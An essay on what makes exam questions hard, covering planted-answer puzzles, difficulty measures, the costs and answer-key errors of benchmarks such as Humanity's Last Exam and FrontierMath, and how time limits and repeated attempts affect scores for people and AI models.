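The question "What number am I thinking of?" is as useless in a test as the guessing game in *Ask-E*, because it measures only whether someone knows a secret. Factoring seems more reasonable, because the answer follows from the question. But a setter who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes may be no better at factoring than anyone else, and knows the answer only from having started with the factors.

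How much this matters depends on whose ability the test is meant to measure. If it is only the solver's, the setter's ability is irrelevant. BrowseComp works just as well if its writers would struggle to answer their own questions. But guessing a number never separates better solvers from worse ones, and factoring does so only over a limited range of sizes. Almost everyone can factor 253, and nobody is known to be able to factor the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. For numbers in between, the result depends largely on computing power and on knowing the best methods. A time-lock puzzle is an even weaker measure of ability because the question includes the method, so anyone who can square numbers will eventually solve it, and the solver with the fastest processor will finish first.

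The objection is much more serious if the test is meant to show how capable the *setter* is. The essay *Measuring ASI* proposes such a test for artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than people. The AI would have to write an exam that human experts can't pass, even with their usual tools, but whose answers they can easily verify. A setter with very little intelligence could meet those conditions by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

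In the essay's trial, two models each wrote a question that relied on a hidden answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a particular 20-word sentence about AI, giving the first letter of each word, a total Scrabble score of 204 and a total of 14,048 for the numerical codes of its characters. Other sentences would surely fit as well. Gemini's own sentence doesn't quite fit, because the total should be 14,016. Gemini had counted the opening capital M as a small m. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words and asked for the rule behind them, but the rule in its answer key failed on the first word.

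### Solving it without the key

To fix this, a February 2026 addendum to *Measuring ASI* proposes that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A reader of the essay suggested a variant in which a different AI, or a new copy of the same one, must be able to solve it. Using a new copy is a practical way to apply the original rule, since the AI that set the test can't be relied on to forget the answer.

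The repair usually rules out "What number am I thinking of?" But if a model nearly always picks 37 when asked for a number, a new copy will probably guess 37. A different model would be a better check if it doesn't share the habit.

Factoring fails when the numbers are large enough to make it hard, because a setter who doesn't know the primes has to search for them like everyone else. When the numbers are small, both the setter and the solvers pass. A setter with a much larger computer might pass at some size where the solvers fail, but the test would then mainly measure the computer.

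The time-lock puzzle passes because a setter without the primes can do the squarings like any other solver, and a one-day puzzle would take the setter a day on the same machine. This is a problem for the repair, because the puzzle is also the question that reveals least about anyone's intelligence.

BrowseComp gives a mixed result. If its writers are about as good at searching as the people in the trial, they could solve roughly three in ten of their questions without the key. Under the reader's variant, most of the questions probably pass today, since each of the eleven models solved more than half. But none of the models the writers had tried could solve the questions when they were written. The same question can therefore fail the repair when it is written and pass later.

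Requiring a setter to prove that it can solve its own question means it must do the work of answering at least once, which cancels most of the effort saved by starting with the answer. The extra work may be worthwhile in a test of the setter, but the requirement would exclude some useful questions from a test of the solver.

Hernández-Orallo's work provides an example. The setter starts from a rule such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which a small language model carries out. The solver sees

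Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro

and has to continue the list. The setter must be able to carry out the rule, but need not be able to discover it from the list. This matters little with an easy list like this one, but it lets a weak setter pose questions that much stronger solvers can't answer.

To estimate difficulty, Hernández-Orallo uses a measure that goes back to Levin:

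difficulty = minimum of (cost of the rule in bits + log2 of the number of steps needed to run it).

The minimum is over all rules that give the right continuation. A rule takes few bits if a language model that has seen the visible terms gives its wording a high probability. The steps are the pieces of text that the model processes. If the best rule takes 20 bits and 1,024 steps, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Each further bit doubles the work of searching for the rule. In practice the setter can only score a question by the best rule it has found, so the question may be easier than its score suggests.

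Every rule that fits the visible terms and is about as simple as the setter's must also give the same continuation, so that the solver doesn't have to guess which rule the setter had in mind. The series a, b, b, c, c doesn't meet this condition. If each letter appears as many times as its position in the alphabet, the next term is c. If a appears once and every other letter twice, the next term is d. Showing more terms usually rules out the alternatives.

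Hernández-Orallo tried the questions on twelve models. Success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent decline. A model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, was enough to calculate the difficulties. The result suggests, though from only twelve models, that a setter can rank solvers with questions it couldn't answer itself. For this purpose, it seems to matter more that the question determines the answer than that the setter can find it. "What number am I thinking of?" doesn't determine its answer, and a BrowseComp question does so only if no other answer fits the clues.

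### Hardness that nobody has proved

Rivest and colleagues note that calculating φ(n) from n is provably as hard as factoring n. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because many capable mathematicians have looked for a fast method and none has published one, and AI systems have recently joined the search.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

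The next announcement did concern cryptography in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that tests of unreleased models had led each company to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were always there. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer, post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

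The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, describe the methods or give exact dates for the discoveries, so it doesn't show whether factoring has become easy. According to the statement, the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards set by the US agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics. They are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, another branch of mathematics that cryptographers use.

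The secrecy is a problem for anyone who sets questions of this kind, because a solver may already have an unpublished method for a question the setter believes is out of reach. The solver would then be the one with private information, and a correct answer might show only that the solver had that method.

A correct answer would at least be easy to confirm. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, similarly notes that anyone can check the cryptographic attack on a weaker version of HAWK by running its code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle speed-up like the one against AES is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts may still have to decide whether the theorem states the right thing.

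If somebody found a fast way to factor, time-lock puzzles would fail too, because a solver who can factor n can calculate φ(n) and take the setter's shortcut. Other mathematical questions with planted answers might survive. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green welcomes AI's new skill at breaking ciphers because it comes while people are still choosing replacements for the old ones. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems, or that we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where public-key cryptography is impossible. Factoring can't be reliably hard in Minicrypt, because cryptographers know how to build public-key cryptography from it. But Professor Grouse could still stump Gauss there by setting a question with a planted answer.

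## Hard questions made by expert labour

Historians and mathematicians usually have to spend working hours making a question hard, because they can't start from a secret as the setter of a factoring puzzle can. They may spend the time acquiring knowledge that few people have, combining ideas that others haven't combined, or closing off shortcuts. They also spend time on trial runs and on writing questions that fail them.

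### What one question costs

Few testing organisations publish what a question costs them. One exception is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what American schoolchildren know. According to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), writing and reviewing one multiple-choice question costs $1,000 to $2,500. Trying it out on pupils costs another $25,000 to $35,000, and about half of all new questions fail at that stage.

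At the middle of each range, a question costs $1,750 to write and $30,000 to try out. Setters need two attempts to get one usable question, so each usable question costs about $63,500, including only $3,500 for writing. The true figure is probably lower, because the trial costs seem to include a share of fixed expenses such as planning and equipment, and writers can revise a rejected question and try it again. Other programmes spend much less. The National Academies panel used a few published figures and its members' own experience to estimate that writing, reviewing and piloting a question usually costs between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000.

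NAEP therefore spends most of its money on finding out how hard a question is, rather than on making it hard. More elaborate questions also cost more to write. A NAEP question that belongs to a longer scenario costs $6,000 to $20,000 to write and review. Simple questions can be cheaper if a program produces them from a template, but an estimate the panel cites suggests that this saves money only when a narrow topic needs more than about 173 to 247 questions, whereas NAEP needs a few.

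### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), a 2023 set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was an early attempt to buy harder questions for AI models. Its setters wanted questions that specialists could answer but other people couldn't, even with web access. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that experts in the field scored about 65% and non-experts with web access scored about 34%.

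Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed blindly, the non-experts knew or found the answers to about 12% of the questions, and the experts to about 53%. Searching can't have helped the non-experts much, because finding the answer to a question in organic chemistry requires knowing enough chemistry to recognise it.

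The experts' score is harder to interpret, because the percentage alone doesn't show why they failed a third of the questions. The questions may have been hard even for specialists, or some of the answer keys may have been wrong.

GPQA is no longer difficult for AI models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version that most people use, from its main index because models had saturated it, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. Among humans, the questions presumably still separate chemists from historians as well as they did in 2023.

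### Problems that take a mathematician days

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. The problems range from heavy computation in number theory to abstract questions in category theory. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours to solve, and that the hardest take several days. The most difficult problems are in a separate set called Tier 4.

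Solvers submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, instead of choosing from a list of options. A blind guess is therefore much less likely to be right than in GPQA. Solvers can also run code while they work, for up to 30 seconds at a time, so a problem that a computer can solve by quickly trying every case would not stay hard, even if the setter expected it to take a lot of theory.

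Keeping the problems private also prevents models from finding them online, so models are allowed to search the web for mathematical papers. But the protection is incomplete, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the company has 28 of the set's 48 non-public problems, with solutions, and that Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

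OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of those 48 problems (13%) in one run and six in another, for a total of eight different problems. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version of Tier 4, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the correction changed or removed some problems, but it affected far too few to explain a rise of this size.

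### Seventy thousand attempts

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected questions from a much larger group of people for Humanity's Last Exam, which they released in early 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the $500,000 in prizes they offered, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

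The makers first tested each question on the AI models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, adding o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Every model had to fail a question that called for a short written answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. The final public set has 2,500 questions, and the makers hold others back in case models have learned the public ones.

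That is 28 attempts and $200 in prize money for each public question. The comparison with NAEP's tens of thousands of dollars is unfair, because it leaves out the reviewers' time and the hours contributors gave in the hope of a prize or co-authorship. But there was also a real saving, because testing a draft question on six models costs far less than trying it out on a sample of schoolchildren.

Many of the questions require rare knowledge. One published example requires knowing how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, Cohen (2025) describes trying the 16 history questions in an early version of the exam. Cohen, who has a doctorate in history, got one right, with some help from the multiple-choice format. Four of the 16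 were about naval battles. Others were long, winding stories full of obscure terms that seemed meant to confuse a machine.

In *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* (Wadham College, 2025), Demosthenes Patramanis, a philosophy lecturer at Oxford, said the aim was not to trick a model with odd phrasing, since its failure would then reveal little about its reasoning. One of his two questions grew out of doctoral research on Plato. The models he tried all got it wrong, though some of their reasoning went in the right direction. On the other question, none of them reasoned correctly. A setter can learn more from reading failed attempts than from the filter, which records only whether the final answer matched the key.

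The makers also looked for questions that a search could answer. If a model answered a question correctly with search tools but not without them, someone checked it by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Removing these questions made little difference to the models' scores.

Those scores started very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 21.6% and GPT-5 reached 25.3%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, which accounts for some of the difference.

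### Hard for which solver?

The makers acknowledge that the first scores were low partly by design, because they had removed the questions that models could answer. A question that survives this filtering is hard for the models used to filter, but it may not be hard for anyone else.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) collected 544 prompts that are easy to explain and easy for people to solve, but that can still defeat a leading model. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models get 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but average only 85.8% when they have to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related prompts. Most of the remaining failures involve seeing what is in a picture. A setter who judged difficulty only by the models'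 mistakes could fill an exam with questions like these, which people find easy.

A filter can also keep questions that a model failed only by chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the setter keeps the 700 that it fails on one attempt. When the model tries those 700 again, it gets about 210 right, which is still 30%. The setter has discarded 300 questions without making the test any harder. If instead the model could always answer 300 of the questions and never the other 700, the same filter would reduce its score to zero. Real models fall between these two cases, which is one reason why o1 got 8% on an exam made up mostly of questions it had failed before.

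The best way to check whether the questions were hard only for the models used to filter them is to try them on another model. DeepSeek R1, which the makers don't list among their filter models, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, about the same as o1. The questions were therefore hard for that whole generation of models, not just the few used as filters. GPT-5 and its successors scored higher, which showed that much of the difficulty was specific to the earlier generation.

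Setters still filter questions against models, though some do so less strictly. Artificial Analysis now uses a hard subset of the CritPt physics problems in its index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 30 of the 70 problems that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. A problem stays in if even one model failed once, so the filter mainly removes problems that no longer separate the best models, and it doesn't favour problems that all of them fail.

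### What the prizes rewarded

The prize rules of Humanity's Last Exam may have encouraged contributors to write several fairly easy questions rather than one very hard one. A doctoral student with a free weekend could use it to write one excellent question or several decent ones, perhaps from material already at hand. Several entries give several chances of a prize, and most people would rather have a good chance of $500 than a small chance of $5,000.

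Suppose the student has 20 hours, enough to write one careful question or four quicker ones. The careful question has a 10% chance of winning $5,000 and a 40% chance of winning $500, so it earns $700 on average and nothing half the time. Each quicker question has a 1% chance of winning $5,000 and a 35% chance of winning $500. Together the four earn $900 on average, and if their chances are independent, the student wins nothing only 17% of the time.

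These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the extra care helps. If the extra care raised the chance of the large prize from 10% to 20%, the single question would be worth $1,200 on average, and only a cautious student would still prefer to write four. The prizes did give some reward for quality, since the top prize was ten times the lower one, but the offer of co-authorship did not, because one accepted question of any standard was enough to earn it.

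A contributor whose web page is titled *Humanity's Last Exam* had 14 questions accepted and received $500 in total. So some people did submit many questions, but doing so didn't necessarily pay well. These figures don't show whether the 14 questions were easy.

Two other features of the exam have the same effect. A reviewer with limited time can see at once that a question is full of technical terms, but may need hours to discover that a simply worded one is very hard. Reviewers may therefore have let through too many questions that only sound difficult. Every question must also have a known answer, which excludes much of what makes research hard. Mathematicians often know only that a quantity lies between two limits, so a setter can't ask for its exact value. The setter can ask the solver to reproduce one of the known limits, but that is easier than the original research because the solver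 knows what to aim for.

The makers present the prizes mainly as a way to attract qualified people, especially those with advanced degrees. They rely on the filter and the reviewers to ensure that the questions are difficult. Scale Labs, in Scale AI's own account, adds that human reviewers verified that the questions were hard enough. This only partly answers the argument. The filter did set a minimum difficulty, since a question that any of the models could answer would usually have failed it. But that minimum was set by what the models of 2024 couldn't do, and once a question met it, the contributor had little reason to spend another ten hours making it harder. The reviewers could have corrected for this by working through the solutions in full, but the makers didn't expect them to.

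### When few people can check the key

As questions become harder, fewer people can tell whether the answer key is right. Humanity's Last Exam asked reviewers to judge whether questions followed the guidelines rather than confirm every solution, because many submissions were too specialised for reviewers to verify. After the release, the makers invited the public to report errors and checked each report themselves.

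The test's makers also ran two audits, in which students from leading American universities tried to solve 200 questions from start to finish. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions of the types that had caused trouble. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. If the key were wrong in every such case, a solver who was always right would score about 85%.

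The rate may be higher in some fields. A separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found disagreement on about 18%. The makers report that this would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. An outside audit using roughly that method had found a similar rate. The makers argue that one dissenter shouldn't be enough, because in several cases a single reviewer confirmed the answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

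This is a good argument against counting every objection as an error, but it also means that whether an answer key is judged correct can depend on having the right person on the panel. The makers add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. Others have no quick way to confirm such an answer, whereas they can check the solution to a factoring puzzle by multiplying the two primes.

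Removing questions when models' answers match the key raises the share of questions with wrong keys, because those questions stay in even when the models answer them correctly. The table shows what remains after filtering 1,000 submissions, 50 of them with wrong keys, assuming that models never give the incorrect answer listed in a wrong key.

| Share of sound questions that the models solve | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Wrong keys as a share of what is left |
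|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |

The setters are equally careful in every row, but the models get better at removing sound questions, while the faulty ones stay. In Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than one attempt in five got past the models, so this filtering had probably increased the share of faulty questions substantially before human review began.

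A much larger check came from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by AI models, and their own specialists made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

More than 27% of the exam may have been sound. The revisions cover ambiguous wording and missing conditions as well as wrong answers. The 689 unsettled questions include some in fields where Zhai and colleagues thought correctness was too hard to establish, and many of those may be sound.

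The change in scores gives a better idea of how much the errors mattered. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the gain came from those questions, they made up about a sixth to a third of the exam. That is more than the makers' figure of 15.4%, though the lower end is close to it. These gains should be read with some caution because models helped to find the errors and propose the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but some answer keys may have moved towards the answers that models tend to give.

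The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, they cleaned up the original questions with help from researchers and divided them equally between reasoning and knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% without tools. A failure on HLE-Diamond should be more informative than one on the old exam, because an error in the answer key is less likely to be the cause.

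FrontierMath also contained errors, although professional mathematicians wrote and vetted it. Epoch AI first put the error rate at 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

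Epoch AI corrected or removed a smaller share of the problems in Tier 4 (19 of 50, or 38%) than in the easier tiers (128 of 300, or 43%), even though the fewest people can check Tier 4 answers. However, it removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers. Its list of changes gives no reasons for the removals, but a mistake in a research-level problem may well be harder to correct.

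According to Digital Applied, all the models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed much the same. The old version was therefore not badly misleading about which model was best, but it was misleading about what models couldn't do, because some of the problems they had "failed" had no correct answer in the key. The original vetting had missed these errors, and it took AI models that could do much of the mathematics themselves to find most of them.

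## Time limits and tool bans as sources of difficulty

A setter can make a test harder without changing the questions by allowing less time or fewer tools. This takes almost no work compared with writing harder questions. For example, the earlier puzzle of factoring 62,615,533 needs 999 divisions if candidates try each prime in turn. That takes nearly 17 hours with pen and paper at a minute per division, 83 minutes with a calculator at five seconds per division, and a fraction of a second with a laptop. If the limit is one hour, candidates with a laptop can answer easily, but the others can't finish unless they spot the shortcut.

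A calculator only saves time, so a candidate with enough time could do without one. Other tools supply information that a candidate can't work out, even with more time. In LiveBrowseComp, where every question depends on a recent fact, AI models got almost no answers right without search tools, and thinking for longer would hardly have helped a model that had never come across the facts.

### Speed tests and power tests

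The psychologist Harold Gulliksen formally defined two ideal kinds of test in 1950. In a pure *speed test*, the questions are so easy that anyone could answer all of them, and the score depends on how many a person finishes before time runs out. A pure *power test* has no time limit and questions of varying difficulty, and the score is the number of right answers. Most educational examinations are a mixture, as Jurich explains in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's 2020 collection, *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices*. The setters want to measure power, but the organisers have to set a time limit. In *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?*, Stoevenbelt, Wicherts and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "speeded" for tests that are scored on correct answers but that most people can't finish in time.

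The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined ability in terms of a power test. In the definition that Tijmstra and Bolsinova quote, a person's ability is the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success "in infinite time". In the Rasch formula, this is the point where s equals d for a solver with no time limit. In practice a long limit is enough, because the gains from working more slowly level off.

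Early testers thought that time limits hardly mattered, because they expected the fastest people to be the most able. In 1923 Ruch and Koerth checked this by giving 122 people the US Army's Alpha test. The test-takers wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again, and then in red for as long as they liked. Scores after the standard time correlated 0.966 with scores after double time and 0.945 with final scores, so the limit barely changed the ranking.

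In 1945, Davidson and Carroll pointed out that the final score included every answer in black pencil, so the two scores were bound to agree to some extent. When they measured finishing speed separately, they found that speed and power were distinct and that scores under a time limit reflected both.

Gulliksen proposed measuring how speeded a test is by comparing unreached questions with all the marks that people lose. If U is the number of questions a person doesn't reach and E is that number plus their wrong answers, the index is

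standard deviation of U / standard deviation of E.

The index is 0 in a pure power test, where everyone reaches every question, and 1 in a pure speed test, where nobody answers incorrectly and U therefore equals E. Gulliksen took a value below 0.10 to mean that a test mainly measures power. Under Frances Swineford's simpler and more widely used rule, a test is unspeeded if virtually everyone reaches three-quarters of the questions and at least 80% reach the last one.

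Both methods fail once candidates learn to guess. Someone with a minute left and ten questions to go will fill in ten answers at random and appear to have finished the test. The only reliable way to measure a time limit's effect is to give similar people different amounts of time.

### The same problems under different limits

Suppose two solvers work on the same kind of problem and always get the answer right if they finish. The faster one has a median solving time of 30 minutes and the slower one 60. Their times follow a *lognormal* distribution, so the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of the faster solver's times fall between 13 and 67 minutes.

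With a limit of L minutes and a median of m, the chance of success is

P = Φ((ln L − ln m) / 0.8),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For the slower solver and a 30-minute limit, z is −0.87 and the chance is 19%.

| Time limit | Faster solver | Slower solver | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 1% | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 19% | 31 |
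| 45 minutes | 69% | 36% | 33 |
| 120 minutes | 96% | 81% | 15 |

Cutting the limit from 120 minutes to 30 makes the problems harder for both solvers and doubles the gap between them. Cutting it further to 10 minutes closes most of the gap, because both solvers rarely finish. The gap is widest at about 42 minutes, so a setter who wanted to tell these two solvers apart would choose a limit close to 42 minutes.

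Raising the limit from 30 minutes to 120 narrows the gap between the two solvers in percentage points but widens it slightly in odds, the measure that the Rasch formula uses. The faster solver's odds of success are 4.2 times the slower one's at 30 minutes and 5.5 times at 120. But with only ten problems, the expected scores at 30 minutes, 5 and 2, are easier to tell apart than those at 120, 9.6 and 8.1.

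### How much extra time helps people

The same curves show that the effect of extra time depends on the original limit. Increasing the limit by 50% raises the faster solver's success rate by 19 percentage points when it goes from 30 minutes to 45, but by only 3 when it goes from 120 to 180.

Most large examinations seem to be in the second situation. Bridgeman describes the main experiments in Margolis and Feinberg. Most kept the time fixed, so that everyone in the room could follow the same clock, and varied the number of questions. They then compared scores on the questions that all versions shared.

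| Test | Change in time | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test (published 1972) | From 69 to 89 seconds a question | 22 points at regular centres, 33 at centres for mainly Black colleges |
| SAT, verbal (2000 and 2001) | Up to half as much again | Under 7 points |
| SAT, standard multiple-choice maths (2000 and 2001) | Up to half as much again | At most about 30 points in 2000 and 20 in 2001, for moderately high scorers |
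| GRE, verbal and quantitative (published 2004) | Half as much again | 7 points |
| Stanford Achievement Test (published 2004) | No limit instead of the suggested times | Under one raw mark, and negative in the higher grades |

Scores on the law test had a standard deviation of about 100, so the gains there were about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The difference between the two groups of centres was not statistically significant. The SAT and GRE, American admissions tests for college and graduate school, both used a scale from 200 to 800. Their standard deviations are also about 100, so seven points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

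The SAT results are especially convincing because more than 8,000 students took each version. The experimenters put their questions in an extra section that looked like the rest of the exam, so students had good reason to try hard.

A time limit can still have a large effect on individual questions. In one SAT maths section, 51% of students got a particular question right in the longest version of the section and 61% in the shortest. People who know they will be short of time hurry from the start, so the effect did not show up mainly at the end.

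An experiment on the US medical licensing examination found the same behaviour. Harik and colleagues gave candidates 28, 32, 36, 40 or 44 questions to answer in an hour. In the 44-question version, candidates got an average of 71% right over the first 32 questions. Random guesses and unreached questions alone would have lowered that to 67% by the last question, but it fell to 64%. The other three points were presumably lost by people who read the questions and thought about them, but too quickly.

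Average performance improved as the number of questions fell from 44 to 32, which raised the time per question from 82 to 113 seconds. Cutting the number to 28 brought no further improvement. Candidates still used the extra time, and more than a quarter of them went back to every question.

Extra time helped moderately good students most on the SAT maths section but weaker candidates most on the medical examination, so it is hard to generalise about who gains most. One possible reason is that extra time mainly helps people who were nearly finished, who are the faster solvers under a severe limit and the slower ones under a generous limit. For the two invented solvers, going from 10 minutes to 15 adds 11 points to the faster one's success rate and 3 to the slower one's, while going from 120 to 180 adds 3 and 11. Scoring rules also matter, since the weakest SAT students sometimes did worse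 with more time because they used it to attempt hard questions, and the exam at the time deducted marks for wrong answers.

Differences between men and women also seem to depend on how tight the time limit is. Stoevenbelt and colleagues analysed the answers of 794 university students who had 20 minutes for 30 maths questions, or 40 seconds each. In their model, men and women differed more in how far they got than in how well they answered the questions they reached. But extra time showed no sign of helping either sex more in the SAT experiments, or in a GRE experiment that compared 86 and 129 seconds per maths question. A time limit may therefore affect men and women differently only if it is much stricter than those of the big admissions tests.

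Time limits can also interfere with how setters make questions hard. The GRE used to have a section of logic puzzles, such as scheduling six violinists from Monday to Saturday under a list of conditions. The setters made a puzzle harder by adding conditions, which also made it slower to solve. The test was adaptive, so candidates who did well got harder puzzles and then ran short of time. Among candidates with the same estimated ability when six questions remained, those with more time left averaged 664 points and those with less averaged 639. The second group had better verbal scores, so weaker ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The organisers eventually dropped the section.

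Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, propose ending tight time limits in medical examinations by giving every candidate double time, usually the most that candidates with disabilities can get. Their main evidence is that when everyone has time to finish, students who hand in their papers last do as well on average as those who finish early. A limit that cuts some students off therefore lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to medical knowledge.

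A study of American medical students appears to contradict this. The 449 who had extra time in their entrance examination later passed the licensing examinations less often than the 76,262 who did not. Weiner and colleagues reply that nobody recorded whether the 449 also had extra time in the licensing examinations. They cite a survey of medical schools in which more than half of the students who had extra time at medical school and applied for it in the licensing examinations were refused.

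This argument works well for tests of knowledge. Weiner and colleagues accept that time limits belong in simulations of emergencies such as cardiac arrest, where speed is part of the skill. But double time may be more than most people need. In the licensing experiment, average performance stopped improving once candidates had 38% more time than in the 44-question version, although a few people could still need much more.

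### Eight attempts in half an hour

In half an hour, a person can do half an hour's work, but a company can run eight copies of an AI model and get four hours' work.

Suppose the slower solver in the example is a model with a 19% chance of solving a problem in 30 minutes. If eight copies work independently, the chance that all fail is 0.807^8, or 18%, so at least one succeeds 82% of the time. A single copy would need two hours to do as well. The eight copies use twice as much computing, but they stay within the half-hour limit.

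The calculation assumes that a person or the model itself can recognise a correct answer. This is easy in the example, because a copy that hasn't solved the problem submits nothing. Real models often submit a wrong answer instead. If the company has to pick one of eight answers at random, its chance of success falls back to 19%.

The reason attempts fail matters just as much. Repeated attempts help if success depends on luck, such as which idea a copy happens to try first. They don't help if the model can always solve 19% of the problems and never the rest, because all eight copies then fail on the same ones. In an intermediate case, the model might have a 39% chance of solving each problem in one half of the test and no chance on the other half. Its average for a single attempt is still 19%, but eight attempts solve only 49% of the problems. Copies also can't divide up work that must be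 done in sequence, such as solving a time-lock puzzle.

A time limit in hours is a poor measure of the resources a machine can use to answer a question, because these also depend on how many copies run, how fast the chips are and how the final answer is chosen from the candidates.

### The Olympiad under other rules

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with only pen and paper. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

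The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, responded that it is a mistake to ask simply whether a task is within the ability of current AI, because capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance the AI gets and how people report its results. He illustrated this by imagining changes to the rules for the human teams, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes in full.

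Tao thinks that a team that might otherwise miss a bronze medal could reliably win gold if some of the contest's rules were relaxed, even with the students still writing the solutions. The students could get several days for each problem instead of half a day for three. Their team leader, often a professional mathematician, could rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or allow calculators, algebra software, textbooks and the internet. The six team members could work together, with the leader steering them towards promising approaches and away from dead ends. The leader could also collect solutions from all six and submit only the best, or withdraw the team if none was good enough, so that nobody would hear of its failure.

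Choosing the best of six students' solutions would by itself greatly raise the chance of success. If each student independently has a 19% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 72% of the time. Silent withdrawal doesn't change how well teams perform, but it makes the public record misleading. If ten teams each have a one-in-five chance of gold and only the winners announce their results, about two teams will announce and the success rate will look perfect.

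Several of these changes resemble what the companies did. Google said its model explored many possible solutions in parallel and had access to good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. OpenAI said its model had the same two sessions as the contestants and no tools or internet. Other systems wrote formal proofs that a computer could check. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl writes that people had to adapt the problems for these systems, which still took days to solve them. She also describes models that generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest, and thinks human contestants would probably score higher too if they could do the same. The president of the Olympiad said the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods, including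 how much computing they had used.

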